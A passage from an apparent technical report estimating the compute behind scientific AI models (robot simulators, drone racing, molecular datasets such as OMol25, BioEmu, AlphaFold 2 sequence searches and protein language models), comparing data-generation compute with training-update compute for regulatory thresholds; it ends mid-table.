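Other learning methods, called "off-policy", tolerate older data better because they can learn from the actions of earlier versions. *FlashNav* (2026), a paper on training robots to navigate, describes how these methods let developers choose the number of updates for each step collected. It also points out that faster simulation shifts the balance between collecting experience and learning from it. If each simulated step takes less compute, a developer may prefer to collect new steps instead of reusing old ones, so a more efficient simulator doesn't always lower the ratio of simulation compute to learning compute.

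### Thousands of robots on one GPU

Robot simulators traditionally ran on CPUs. At each step, the CPU calculated the physics, the robot's sensor readings and its reward, then copied the results to a GPU, where a neural network chose the next movements. These were then copied back to the CPU. The copying took time, and the number of CPU cores limited how many robots could train at once.

*Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) presented a simulator from the chipmaker Nvidia that keeps the whole training cycle on the GPU. A GPU does many small calculations at once and is underused unless it has thousands of objects to simulate, so Isaac Gym simulates thousands of copies of a robot together in one scene. Training a simulated four-legged robot to a high score took about 1,000 seconds with 256 copies and about 100 seconds with 8,192, and adding more copies brought no further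 gain.

In a task OpenAI published in 2018, a robot hand turns a cube to a chosen position. OpenAI used 6,144 CPU cores and eight V100 GPUs, and training took 30 hours for a simple network and 17 hours for one with memory. Makoviychuk and colleagues reached similar results in simulation on a single A100 in about 1 hour and 6 hours, respectively.

The total number of operations probably fell along with the time. OpenAI's 30-hour run used 184,000 core-hours, or about 4.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the usual conversion, while an A100 can perform at most 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, even in its fast 16-bit format. The size of the reduction is uncertain because the two projects used different physics engines and the conversion from core-hours is rough.

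This approach has since become common. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) reports that training one network on many tasks used to take days or weeks on thousands of CPU cores and now takes hours on one GPU. Nvidia's successor to Isaac Gym, described in *Isaac Lab* (2025), adds realistic camera images and can spread training over many GPUs. *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2026) lists projects that have used it, including simulated robot soccer and small cars that learn to drift.

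Moving a simulator to a GPU doesn't in itself change S or F, but it makes simulation a much smaller share of the cost of training. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), which presents a collection of robot-training tasks, measured how long each part of training takes on a GPU.

| Share of training time | Balancing a pole on a cart | Picking up a cube with a robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 2% | 24% |
| Drawing camera images | 6% | 18% |
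| Running the network | 1% | 1% |
| Updating the network | 91% | 57% |

Measured in time, the ratios are 1.1 and 1.75. A step of physics took about 20 times as long for the arm as for the cart, because the arm has more joints and makes contact with the cube. Both networks learned from images, which requires a lot of compute per update. A network that receives only joint angles and speeds would need far less compute per update, so physics would take up a larger share.

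Simulation may also become harder to separate from updates. Nvidia plans to connect Isaac Lab to Newton, a differentiable physics engine, which can calculate how a small change in a robot's movements would change the outcome. Training could then run the backward pass through the physics as well as the network. A rule that counted forward and backward passes would have to specify whether the simulator's part of the backward pass belongs to the update.

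### What an outsider could measure

OpenAI Five's simulators ran on ordinary cloud servers, the kind companies rent for websites and databases. An inspector who counted only AI accelerators would have found the optimizers and the GPUs that ran the model during games, but would have missed the simulators' CPUs, which took up 30% of the budget.

Simulators like Isaac Gym run on GPUs, so a count of accelerators includes the hardware used for simulation. But an outsider can't check a developer's figure for the compute spent on training updates without access to the software. The jobs can also be small enough to run on a desktop computer, where an inspector would be unlikely to look.

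Many projects still divide simulation between CPUs and GPUs. According to *Rose* (2026), a paper on scheduling this kind of training, the robot simulators LIBERO and RoboCasa calculate physics on CPUs and draw images on GPUs, while ManiSkill3 and BEHAVIOR-1K can do both on GPUs. *RoboScope Kit* (2026) measured one mixed setup during a test of a finished robot model. Simulation on the CPU took 55% of the time, and the GPU's average utilization was 14.3%. An estimate based only on GPU time and an assumed utilization of 40% would have overstated the GPU's work almost threefold and left out the CPU's work.

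### Swift, a drone racer trained on one workstation

Swift is a racing drone that flies itself using only its onboard sensors and computer. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes its races against three human champions on a real track with seven gates. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human.

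Swift learned to fly by controlling 100 simulated drones at once. A workstation with an Intel i9-12900K processor and an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card completed the 100 million training steps in 50 minutes. Kaufmann and colleagues then recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, used the recordings to correct the simulator, and trained Swift for another 20 million steps.

Both the simulator and the flying network took little compute to run. The simulator calculated the drone's motion, motors and battery, but used simple polynomial formulas for the aerodynamic forces because a neural network would have been too slow. It also didn't generate camera images. On the real drone, a separate network finds the gates in the camera image, and the flying network receives only 31 numbers, such as the drone's speed and the position of the next gate. The flying network has about 21,000 parameters. A second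 network of similar size, used only in training, estimates how well the flight is going.

Updating both networks takes about 2.6 × 10⁵ FLOP per step, or 2.6 × 10¹³ for 100 million steps if training uses each step once. If the simulator kept all 16 of the processor's cores busy for the 50 minutes, it used 13 core-hours, or about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The ratio would then be about 14 with one pass over the data and 2.3 with ten. Proximal policy optimization, the learning method, normally makes several passes over each batch. These figures leave out the gate-finding network and the final 20 million steps, which would add about a fifth.

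Swift's ratio is therefore probably higher than OpenAI Five's when measured in FLOP, possibly nine times as high. But Swift used only 4 × 10¹⁴ to 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in total, less than a hundred-millionth of what OpenAI Five used for updates alone. Even if the graphics card had run at its peak of about 36 trillion FLOP/s for the full 50 minutes, the total would have been only 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

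## Quantum-chemistry data for molecular models

Models of molecules learn from simulations of electrons, which take far more computation than Swift's simulator, which needed only about 13 core-hours. One such dataset, Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25), took 6.6 billion core-hours to calculate.

### What the models learn

Chemists simulate molecules to study, for example, how a drug binds to a protein or how a battery's electrolyte breaks down. They need to know the energy of any given arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. The forces determine where the atoms move next, so a program can shift the atoms slightly, calculate the forces again and repeat. A simulation of this kind, called molecular dynamics, can take millions of steps.

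In his slides *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*, Samuel Blau of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compares three ways to calculate the forces on atoms. A classical force field uses fixed formulas, which are fast but can't describe chemical reactions. Density functional theory (DFT) is accurate but very slow. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a neural network that predicts the energy and forces from the elements and positions of the atoms. Trained on DFT results, it comes close to their accuracy at nearly the speed of a force field.

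The training labels have to come from calculations, because no experiment can measure the force on every atom in millions of chosen arrangements. Exact quantum calculations are feasible only for the smallest molecules. DFT simplifies the problem by working with the density of electrons at each point in space and approximating how the electrons affect each other. The program starts from a guess at the density, calculates a better one, and repeats until the density stops changing. *Open Molecular Crystals 2025 (OMC25) Dataset and Models* (Gharakhanyan, Barroso-Luque and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.5 billion of these rounds for 300 million arrangements of atoms, or about five each.

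The compute needed for DFT rises roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so a molecule with 350 atoms takes about 340 times as much as one with 50 atoms of the same elements. The compute needed for a neural network rises only in proportion to the number of atoms, so training on the larger molecule takes seven times as much. The ratio of simulation compute to training compute is therefore about 49 times higher for the larger molecule.

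### What OMol25 took to make

Meta and Berkeley Lab released OMol25 in May 2025. It contains more than 140 million DFT calculations on biological molecules, metal compounds, electrolytes and other substances (Levine, Shuaibi et al., 2025). It covers 83 elements, and its structures average 50 atoms and have up to 350. Berkeley Lab rounded the computing time to six billion CPU hours and said that 1,000 laptops would need over 50 years to repeat the work. In his slides, Blau puts three of Meta's earlier datasets at about 400 million core-hours each.

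The average is about 47 core-hours per calculation. The dataset has grown since its first release, and if the 6.6 billion core-hours cover only the roughly 100 million calculations in that release, the average is about 66.

At the usual 2.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per core-hour, 6.6 billion core-hours come to 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. A rate of 10¹⁰ operations per second per core, which assumes somewhat busier processors, gives 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The estimate ranges from 2.4 × 10²² FLOP under pessimistic assumptions about the processors to 9.5 × 10²³ under optimistic ones. Meta ran nearly all the calculations on a mixture of servers, so a more exact figure would require knowing how much of the work each type of server did.

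The work would cost about $130 million at two cents per core-hour. The cost to Meta was probably much lower, because it used servers that would otherwise have been idle and interrupted the calculations whenever it needed the machines for more urgent work. The number of operations is the same either way, but a company without a large fleet of servers would have to pay closer to the full price.

### The update compute of the UMA models

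*UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of interatomic potentials from Meta in small (S), medium (M) and large (L) sizes. Meta trained them on OMol25 and four other DFT datasets, which cover catalysts, inorganic materials, molecular crystals and porous materials for capturing carbon dioxide.

These networks pass information between neighboring atoms, so they use most parameters once for every pair of neighbors. The usual rule of six operations per parameter therefore doesn't work. Wood and colleagues calculate that training takes about 9 operations per parameter per pair, or 270 per parameter per atom when each atom has 30 neighbors. They confirmed the formula by counting operations in their code. UMA-M has 1.4 billion parameters but combines them into about 50 million before processing a given structure, so the formula uses the smaller number.

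Pre-training used 16-bit numbers and at most 30 neighbors per atom. Fine-tuning allowed up to 300 neighbors and used 32-bit numbers, because 16-bit arithmetic alone made the models 20–50% less accurate. The table assumes that atoms had about 50 neighbors in fine-tuning and that the batch size stayed the same. It also doubles the fine-tuning compute for UMA-S and UMA-M, which need an extra backward pass to calculate forces from the slope of the energy.

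| | UMA-S | UMA-M | UMA-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per structure | 6 million | 50 million | 700 million |
| Atoms processed in pre-training | 148 billion | 92 billion | 114 billion |
| Atoms processed in fine-tuning | 88 billion | 24 billion | 15 billion |
| Update compute (FLOP) | 7.1 × 10²⁰ | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 2.6 × 10²² |
| OMol25 compute / update compute | 220 | 68 | 6 |

The operation count for UMA-L fits the pre-training budget of around 10²² FLOP that Wood and colleagues give. The hardware method would have overestimated the compute, because the chips apparently reached only about 8% of their peak. Pre-training took 128 H100 chips 25 days. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed 40% utilization, that would be 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, five times the operation count.

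Updates to the three models took about 2.9 × 10²² FLOP in total. Adding Blau's figures for the three earlier datasets to the figure for OMol25 gives 7.8 billion core-hours, or 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, so the family's total-to-update ratio is about 7. It could be anywhere from 2 to 39 because the conversion from core-hours to FLOP is uncertain. The estimate leaves out the crystal dataset and later additions to the other datasets. It also leaves out some updates, since Meta first trained the models on a partial version of OMol25 and later retrained UMA-S and UMA-M on all of it. Retraining those two adds about a tenth to the update compute.

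The ratio depends heavily on UMA-L, which accounts for 90% of the family's updates. Wood and colleagues describe UMA-L as a proof of principle for studying the effects of size. If UMA-L is excluded as an experiment, the ratio for the other two models is about 63.

The gap is also wider in money than in FLOP. Training all three models took about 270,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $810,000 at $3 an hour. The core-hours for OMol25 alone would cost about 160 times as much.

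### Choosing which structures to calculate

Since each label takes so much compute, the choice of structures matters. In active learning, developers train a model on the data they have, use it to find structures it handles badly, label those with DFT, and train again. This avoids using core-hours on structures the model already predicts well.

OMol25 used a simple form of this. Levine and colleagues trained three models on about half of the data from the main areas of chemistry, then used them and an existing model to run short molecular simulations. They took random snapshots from these simulations and calculated them with DFT to add variety and to catch structures where the models behaved unrealistically. A stricter version would select only the snapshots for which the models' predictions were least certain.

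Active learning makes the data depend on a particular model, as self-play does, but less so, because the model only influences which structures are chosen. DFT still calculates the labels, so they are equally correct for any other model, though another model might benefit more from different structures.

Levine and colleagues also tested how much accuracy would be lost with a smaller dataset by training the same networks on a sample of 4 million structures, about one thirty-fifth of the full set. For a network with 51 million parameters, the average energy error on new compositions was 2.05 kcal/mol with the sample and 1.35 with the full set. At the average computing time per calculation, the sample would have taken about 190 million core-hours, so the other 6.4 billion reduced this error by a third. That reduction is useful because chemists usually aim for an error of about 1 kcal/mol, but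 most of the improvement in accuracy came from a small part of the computing.

Producing a dataset can take many more calculations than its size suggests. For the crystal dataset, Gharakhanyan and colleagues started with random crystals and used DFT to move the atoms step by step toward a stable arrangement. Each step depended on the one before, so they had to compute them all, but they kept only about a tenth because neighboring steps are nearly identical. Multiplying the 27 million published structures by the compute needed for one calculation would therefore underestimate the total by a factor of about 11.

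### Cheaper labels

Developers can also use a less exact method for most of the labels. The QCML dataset, cited in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), combines 33.5 million DFT calculations with 14.7 billion "semi-empirical" ones, which replace the slowest parts of the calculation with values fitted in advance. QCML has about 100 times as many labels as OMol25, so the number of labels in a dataset is a poor indicator of the compute used to produce them.

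A trained potential can also produce labels. By the same operation counts as above, UMA-S needs about 9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to calculate the energy and forces of a 50-atom structure, compared with roughly 1.1 × 10¹⁵ for an average OMol25 calculation. Labeling 140 million structures this way would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of what OMol25 took.

A model trained on those labels would also learn the mistakes in them. For example, in a test by Levine and colleagues, the newest version of UMA-S was off by an average of 5.7 kcal/mol when predicting the energy difference between two magnetic states of the same molecule. The new model's labels took 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to generate, but that figure leaves out the 10²³ FLOP of earlier DFT calculations that made them possible.

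### BioEmu and long protein simulations

Proteins move constantly, and their movements affect which drugs can bind to them. BioEmu, a model from Microsoft Research, generates many of the shapes a protein takes instead of predicting a single structure. It learned partly from molecular dynamics simulations that use classical force fields. Each simulation step takes little computation but covers only about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second). Simulating a microsecond takes about a billion steps, and a millisecond a trillion, according to *Assessing the Performance of BioEmu in Understanding Protein Dynamics*.

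*Seek and You Shall Fold* (2025) describes three stages in BioEmu's training. The model learned first from a database of structures predicted by AlphaFold, another AI model, then from more than 200 milliseconds of simulated motion, and finally from laboratory measurements of protein stability. At one femtosecond per step, 200 milliseconds takes 2 × 10¹⁴ steps. If a protein and the water around it have 30,000 atoms, and each atom takes 10,000 operations per step, the simulations used 6 × 10²² FLOP. Steps of four femtoseconds, which are common, would reduce this to 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. Both figures are rough because the size of the simulated systems varies widely.

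Even the lower figure is more than half of UMA-L's update compute. If BioEmu's updates had taken as much compute as UMA-L's, its ratio of total to update compute would be between 1.6 and 3.3. They probably took much less, which would make the ratio higher. Including the compute another network used to predict the AlphaFold structures would raise it further.

The trained model is much faster than the simulations. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* puts BioEmu's output at thousands of protein shapes per GPU-hour. In *BioEmu2*, Gastegger, Foster and colleagues (2026) present a successor that can also predict how a structure changes over time, in jumps of up to several microseconds. They used it to follow a small protein binding to a larger one in 500 runs of 6.5 milliseconds each. Under the assumptions above, ordinary simulation of the same total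 length would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, so one large study could save more compute than the original 200 milliseconds of training data required.

That saving is real only if the predictions are right. Nearly all of BioEmu2's data on motion comes from simulations of up to one microsecond, and Gastegger and colleagues say that its predictions for slower processes should count as hypotheses until experiments confirm them. They also found that the first BioEmu still does better on single proteins, probably because it was trained on stability measurements and the new release hasn't been yet. Some experimental data can apparently make up for a shortage of simulation.

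### Spreading the cost of a dataset

Anyone can download OMol25, so it makes sense to divide its compute among the models that use it. If generating a dataset took G operations, n models share it equally, and a model's own updates took U, then

total-to-update ratio = 1 + G / (n × U)

With G = 1.6 × 10²³, the ratios for models the size of the UMA family are:

| Models sharing OMol25 | UMA-S size | UMA-M size | UMA-L size |
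|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 69 | 7 |
| 10 | 23 | 7.8 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Ten users is a realistic minimum, since the OMol25 paper alone tests ten models trained on some version of the full dataset. Blau counted 30 citations in the first ten weeks, though many were probably from people who used the models or the data in other ways. Even if the compute spent on the dataset were divided among 100 users, the share for a model as small as UMA-S would be more than twice the compute spent on its training updates.

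However, the number of users isn't known when someone trains the first model, so that model's share would start at 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP and fall every time another group used the data. Equal shares would also assign a student project as much compute as a commercial model. Dividing the compute in proportion to each model's updates would avoid that, but every user would have to report its training.

Datasets also lose value over time because different DFT settings give different energies for the same structure, so developers can't simply combine old labels with new ones. Levine and colleagues recalculated several earlier datasets with more accurate settings for OMol25, and these structures and variations on them make up about a quarter of its atoms. In *Hierarchical universal open structure dataset for atomistic modeling*, Chorna, Malosso and colleagues (2026) combined almost 1.7 billion public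 structures, including those in OMol25, and removed all the labels because they couldn't make them consistent. Researchers who use this collection can skip finding structures, but they have to run the quantum calculations again.

Recalculating everything would take about 80 billion core-hours at OMol25's average, or 12 times OMol25's total. Chorna and colleagues therefore ranked the structures so that each new one differs as much as possible from those already chosen. They judged similarity with a network trained partly on the internal features of five existing potentials. The 16.8 million most varied structures would take about 790 million core-hours at the same average, though the true figure could be lower because the ranking favors small structures. The ranking also shows where new calculations would fill the largest gaps.

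Other projects in 2026 added substances that earlier datasets lacked. OMol25 has no radioactive elements beyond bismuth and originally had no polymers. *Expanding Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials to 97 Elements Towards Nuclear Applications* (2026) presents a dataset of heavy elements, calculated partly on Japanese university supercomputers. Meta added a new polymer dataset to the training data for its newest UMA-S. Datasets like these add to the compute behind a model without replacing earlier data.

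### Is a public dataset a cost to its next user?

In one sense, the compute used to generate a public dataset doesn't belong to a later model trained on it, because the calculations are finished and another download uses almost no compute. The base model in *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (2026) took 1,402 H100-hours to train on OMat24, Meta's public dataset of inorganic materials. That training would cost about $4,200 at $3 an hour, while the dataset's roughly 400 million core-hours would cost $8 million at two cents each. Counting those core-hours toward the new model would make it look like a large computing project, when a small group could have trained it on seven H100s in just over a week.

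The argument for counting the compute used to generate the data is that the model's abilities depend on the dataset, however it was obtained. Someone without access to OMat24 would have to repeat the calculations or accept a worse model. If compute is counted to estimate how capable a model might be, leaving out data generation would put this model in the same class as one trained for 1,402 hours on a few thousand structures.

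Both arguments are sound because they concern different quantities. The compute a developer used shows what resources it needed, and an inspector could look for the machines. The compute behind the model, including what was used to produce public data, shows how much work went into its abilities. For a company that makes its own dataset and keeps it private, the two quantities are equal for the first model but differ from the second onward, since reusing private data takes no more compute than downloading public data.

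A single compute figure that left out public data would also fall when a developer published its dataset. The UMA family took about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP including the simulations. An exemption for public data would reduce that to 2.9 × 10²² once the datasets were released, although the models and the computing behind them would not have changed. A developer near a compute threshold could stay under it by having a partner generate and publish the data first. Limiting the exemption to data from unrelated organizations would prevent the simplest version of this, and Meta's simulations would then count toward UMA but not toward a university's model trained on the same files.

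## Sequence-alignment search in protein structure prediction

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in a prediction contest in 2020, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. Before its neural network runs, other programs search databases representing more than two billion known proteins for ones related to the new protein. Downloading these public databases takes almost no compute, but the search has to be repeated for every new protein. It runs on CPUs and often takes longer than the network does.

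### Why related sequences reveal a structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, which come in 20 kinds. The chain folds, so two residues that are far apart in the sequence can touch. Related proteins in different species usually fold into much the same shape, even though their sequences have diverged.

Suppose a large residue at position 12 fits against a small one at position 80. A mutation to a smaller residue at position 12 leaves a gap, which can weaken the protein. A second mutation, to a larger residue at position 80, fills the gap. Organisms with both mutations do better than those with only one, so across many species the two positions tend to change together. A program that detects this pattern can infer that the two positions are probably neighbors, and enough such pairs leave few possible shapes for the protein.

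To compare positions across related sequences, a program arranges them in a multiple sequence alignment, with one sequence per row and one position per column. *Classifying Metamorphic versus Single-Fold Proteins with Statistical Learning and AlphaFold2* (2025) points out that columns with little variation are also useful. In the protein KaiB, for example, the residues around positions 10 to 15 are nearly the same in every relative, and they form part of a β-sheet, a flat structure.

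An alignment needs enough different sequences to show these patterns. Jumper, Evans and colleagues found in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) that accuracy drops substantially below about 30 sequences and improves little beyond 100.

### How AlphaFold 2 finds them

AlphaFold 2 uses three search programs that predate it. The database sizes below are for the versions that Kallenborn, Chacon and colleagues used to test AlphaFold 2 in *GPU-accelerated homology search with MMseqs2* (2025).

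1. JackHMMER turns the new sequence into a profile, a table that scores each of the 20 amino acids at each position. It compares the profile with every sequence in UniRef90 (139 million sequences) and MGnify (287 million, from environmental samples). Quick filters reject most sequences, and only the rest get a full alignment that allows for missing or extra residues.
2. HHblits searches Uniclust30 and the Big Fantastic Database (BFD), which group similar proteins into 15 million and 66 million families. It searches three times and adds the matches to the profile after each round, so the next round can find more distant relatives.
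3. HHsearch looks for relatives whose structures are already known, which the network can use as templates.
4. The network receives a sample of the alignment. It passes information back and forth between the aligned sequences and a table of residue pairs, then places the residues in space. By default it feeds the result back through itself three times.

Much of this searching is redundant. When Jumper and colleagues repeated their contest predictions without BFD, average accuracy fell by 0.4 points on a 100-point scale. It fell by 0.7 points without MGnify and by 6.1 points without both. Accuracy hardly changed for most proteins, but it fell by more than 20 points for a few. Nobody knows beforehand which proteins will be affected this much, so AlphaFold 2 runs the full search on every protein.

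### The compute behind the training

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 TPU v3 cores, for about a week on pieces of 256 residues and then four more days on longer pieces. A board of these chips has eight cores and a peak speed of 420 trillion FLOP/s. At 33% utilization, 16 boards running for 11 days perform

16 × 420 × 10¹² × 0.33 × 950,400 = 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The speed and utilization come from a blog post, *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*. Its estimates for other models assume four cores per board, and using that assumption here would double the result.

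The final model needed an earlier training run because it was trained by self-distillation. Jumper and colleagues first trained a model and used it to predict structures for 355,993 sequences from Uniclust30. They then trained a new model from scratch with the same settings, drawing 75% of its examples from the more confident predictions and 25% from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of structures measured in laboratories. They trained the second model on smaller samples of each alignment and cropped pieces of each protein so that it couldn't simply copy the first model's predictions, and it was considerably more accurate.

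Making the predictions took much less compute than training the model. Each of the 355,993 sequences required four forward passes through the network, or 1.4 million in total. Training on about 10 million examples takes the equivalent of at least 30 million forward passes, so the predictions add about 5% to the training compute. The true figure could be several times higher because whole proteins are often longer than the 256-residue pieces used in training.

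DeepMind didn't release its alignments, so other researchers had to rebuild them. *OpenProteinSet* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2023) reports that a public replacement took more than four million hours of computation. The researchers made three alignments for each of 140,000 protein chains in the PDB and one for each of about 16 million families in Uniclust30. To get a varied set for self-distillation, they repeatedly removed the family whose representative appeared in the most other alignments. They also dropped very short and very long proteins and alignments with fewer than 200 sequences. This left 270,262 of the 16 million alignments, and the rest were used only to select that set.

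If each of the four million hours is one core-hour, the usual conversion gives about 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Work | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Updating the final model | 2.1 × 10²¹ |
| Updating the initial model | 2.1 × 10²¹ |
| Predicting structures for self-distillation | 10²⁰, possibly several times more |
| Building the alignments | 10²⁰ |

The total-to-update ratio is about 2.1, and the initial model accounts for nearly all of the excess over 1. DeepMind trained five final models with different random seeds. If they all shared one initial model and each took a full run, the ratio falls to about 1.2. Ahdritz and colleagues did not train an initial model when they used their data to train OpenFold, a copy of AlphaFold 2. They predicted the structures in that data with DeepMind's published parameters, because training the full model from scratch was too expensive. OpenFold scored 73.8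 on the 2022 contest proteins, compared with 74.6 for AlphaFold 2.

Computing the alignments adds 5% to the FLOP of the training run but costs more than the run. The alignments' four million core-hours cost $80,000 at two cents each, while training on 64 TPU chips (two cores each) for 11 days would cost about $51,000 even at $3 per chip-hour.

These figures exclude the laboratory work behind the PDB. Jumper and colleagues estimated that each structure took months to years of work, and laboratories had solved the structures of about 100,000 different proteins. At six months each, that is about 50,000 years of work.

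### Searching for each new protein

Training reuses the same alignments, but a user with a new protein needs a new one. Over 10 million training examples, the final model was trained on each predicted structure about 20 times, or more if the confidence filter removed many of the structures.

On a V100 GPU, one AlphaFold 2 model takes 0.6 minutes for a protein of 256 residues, 1.1 minutes for 384 and 2.1 hours for 2,500. AlphaFold 2 normally runs all five models and keeps the most confident result, so a protein of 384 residues takes about 5.5 minutes. A single sensitive sequence-alignment search can take several hours, according to Ahdritz and colleagues. Kallenborn and colleagues timed the whole process for 20 difficult contest proteins on a server with 128 CPU cores and a GPU newer than the V100. Alignment took 83% of the time.

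Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* counts 214 million predicted structures in DeepMind's public AlphaFold database. At three core-hours per protein, the searches for these structures would have taken about 640 million core-hours, or 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is seven times the update compute of one AlphaFold 2 model. The real figure could be much lower if DeepMind used a faster search. This compute counts as use of the finished system, so neither the update compute nor the total-to-update ratio includes it.

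### Why FLOP describe the search badly

The first filter in a sensitive search slides the profile along each database sequence and looks for the best match without gaps. It fills in a table with one row per position in the profile and one column per residue in the database sequence:

M[i, j] = max(M[i−1, j−1] + Q[i, sⱼ], 0)

Here Q[i, sⱼ] is the profile's score for finding residue sⱼ at position i. Each cell adds that score to the running total from the previous pair of positions and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. The largest value in the table is the match score. Each cell takes one addition and two comparisons, including the one that tracks the largest value.

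For a protein of 300 residues and the 426 million sequences in UniRef90 and MGnify, with an assumed average of 250 residues, the alignment table has 3.2 × 10¹³ cells. Filling it in takes about 10¹⁴ operations, but the number that count as FLOP depends on the hardware. On a CPU, the search program MMseqs2 stores the scores as 8-bit integers, so the strict FLOP count is zero. On an L40S GPU, Kallenborn and colleagues use 16-bit floating-point numbers, which raises the count to 10¹⁴. Nvidia's H100 can use 16-bit integers instead, which brings it back to zero. A rule that covers "integer or floating-point operations", as a former US reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences did, avoids this problem.

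Even a count of all operations would be a poor guide to running time, because a slow disk can double the length of a search without adding any operations. At the speed Kallenborn and colleagues measured on real sequences, an L40S could fill in the table in about three seconds. But the sequences take up 107 GB at one byte per residue, so the GPU would have to read about 38 GB per second, several times faster than a typical solid-state drive can supply. When the data come from the computer's main memory instead, the search runs at 63–65% of its speed with everything in GPU memory. The original AlphaFold 2 databases fill more than two terabytes, and HHblits also needs a lot of working memory.

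In a test on random sequences, the MMseqs2 filter reached 58% of the GPU's theoretical maximum speed when the data was already in GPU memory. Under those conditions, arithmetic is the main limit on speed, as it is for a neural network.

### Cutting the cost of the search

ColabFold, a free version of AlphaFold 2, replaces the slower search programs with MMseqs2. Mirdita, Schütze and colleagues (2022) report that this makes the search 40 to 60 times faster. Across all the proteins in the 2020 contest, ColabFold scored 0.887 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.888 for AlphaFold 2.

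Much of the gain comes from comparing fewer sequences. MMseqs2 first searches for short matching pieces in an index held in memory. ColabFold searches 29.3 million cluster representatives instead of all 277.5 million sequences in one database, then retrieves the other members of the matching clusters. This alone makes the search about ten times faster. Mirdita and colleagues also merged BFD with MGnify and kept only the ten most varied sequences in each cluster. This cut the merged database from 2.5 billion sequences to 513 million and the memory needed from about 517 GB to 84 GB.

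Kallenborn and colleagues then moved MMseqs2 to a GPU. Their speed-ups imply the following times, with the whole AlphaFold 2 process set to 100.

| System | Search | Network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| ColabFold with MMseqs2 on CPUs | 2.50 | 2.68 | 5.18 |
| ColabFold with MMseqs2 on a GPU | 0.46 | 2.68 | 3.14 |

The GPU version searches 176 times faster than AlphaFold 2 and finishes the whole prediction 31.8 times faster. If the network still took 17 units, the faster search alone would make the whole prediction only 5.7 times faster. ColabFold also runs the network about six times faster, partly because it doesn't prepare the program separately for each of the five models. All three systems were about equally accurate.

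Searching for many proteins at once takes even less compute per protein. Mirdita and colleagues predicted the structures of 1,762 proteins from one microbe. The searches took 113 minutes on 24 CPU cores, or about 1.5 core-minutes per protein, and the network took 46 hours on one GPU. The searches made up 4% of the running time, compared with 83% in the test of AlphaFold 2.

### Alignments in AlphaFold 3 and the open models

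AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can also predict how proteins bind to each other, to DNA and to drug-like molecules, but it still uses alignments. *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (2026) describes two kinds. The program uses one, from UniProt, to pair up proteins from the same species. The other combines matches from UniRef90, MGnify and a smaller version of BFD. Users can save the alignments and make more predictions for the same proteins without searching again.

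The main open alternatives to AlphaFold 3 also use alignments, often computed on servers run by others. *Inference-time optimization for experiment-grounded protein ensemble generation* (2026) describes a setup for Protenix, a reimplementation of AlphaFold 3, that sends sequences to a remote ColabFold server and downloads the results. The drug-discovery system in *El Agente Fármaco* (2026) gets its alignments from a search service run by Nvidia and stores them for later use by Boltz-2, another open model. In both cases, a count of the operations on the user's own machines would not include the search.

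*Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 predicts structures better than Boltz-2, though Boltz-2 can also estimate how strongly a drug binds. Both use alignments, so the comparison doesn't show how much the alignment search contributes.

### Learning the sequences instead of searching them

A protein language model learns from sequence databases once, during training. Developers hide some of the residues in a sequence and train the network to fill them in. To do this well, it has to learn which residues tend to occur together, including pairs that touch in the folded protein. It can then use those patterns on a new protein without searching for related sequences.

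ESMFold, which Meta released in 2022, predicts structures from the output of ESM-2, a language model that Meta trained on about 65 million sequences. *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research* describes ESMFold as 10 to 100 times faster than AlphaFold 2 but less accurate. Ahdritz and colleagues report that in the 2022 contest, systems that used language models instead of alignments did significantly worse on difficult proteins than systems based on AlphaFold 2.

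ESMFold still depended on alignments indirectly. According to *Structural Modeling of Nanobodies*, its training data included about 13 million structures predicted by AlphaFold. Those predictions relied on alignment searches, so ESMFold's users benefit from the searches without running any of their own.

Its successor came out in May 2026. The nonprofit research organization Biohub (2026) trained a new language model, ESMC, on about 2.8 billion sequences and built a structure predictor, ESMFold2, on top of it. Biohub puts the training compute of the largest version of ESMC at 2.37 × 10²³ FLOP, about 110 times the estimate for one AlphaFold 2 run. Even the smallest version, with 300 million parameters, took 1.26 × 10²² FLOP, six times as much as AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI found that the leading protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as the leading specialized models,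 a group that includes AlphaFold.

The extra training seems to have closed the gap in accuracy. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* says that ESMFold2 matches or exceeds AlphaFold 3 on a range of tests, and that it runs about ten times faster without an alignment. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* gives results for predicting how antibodies attach to their targets:

| System | Acceptable predictions |
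|---|---|
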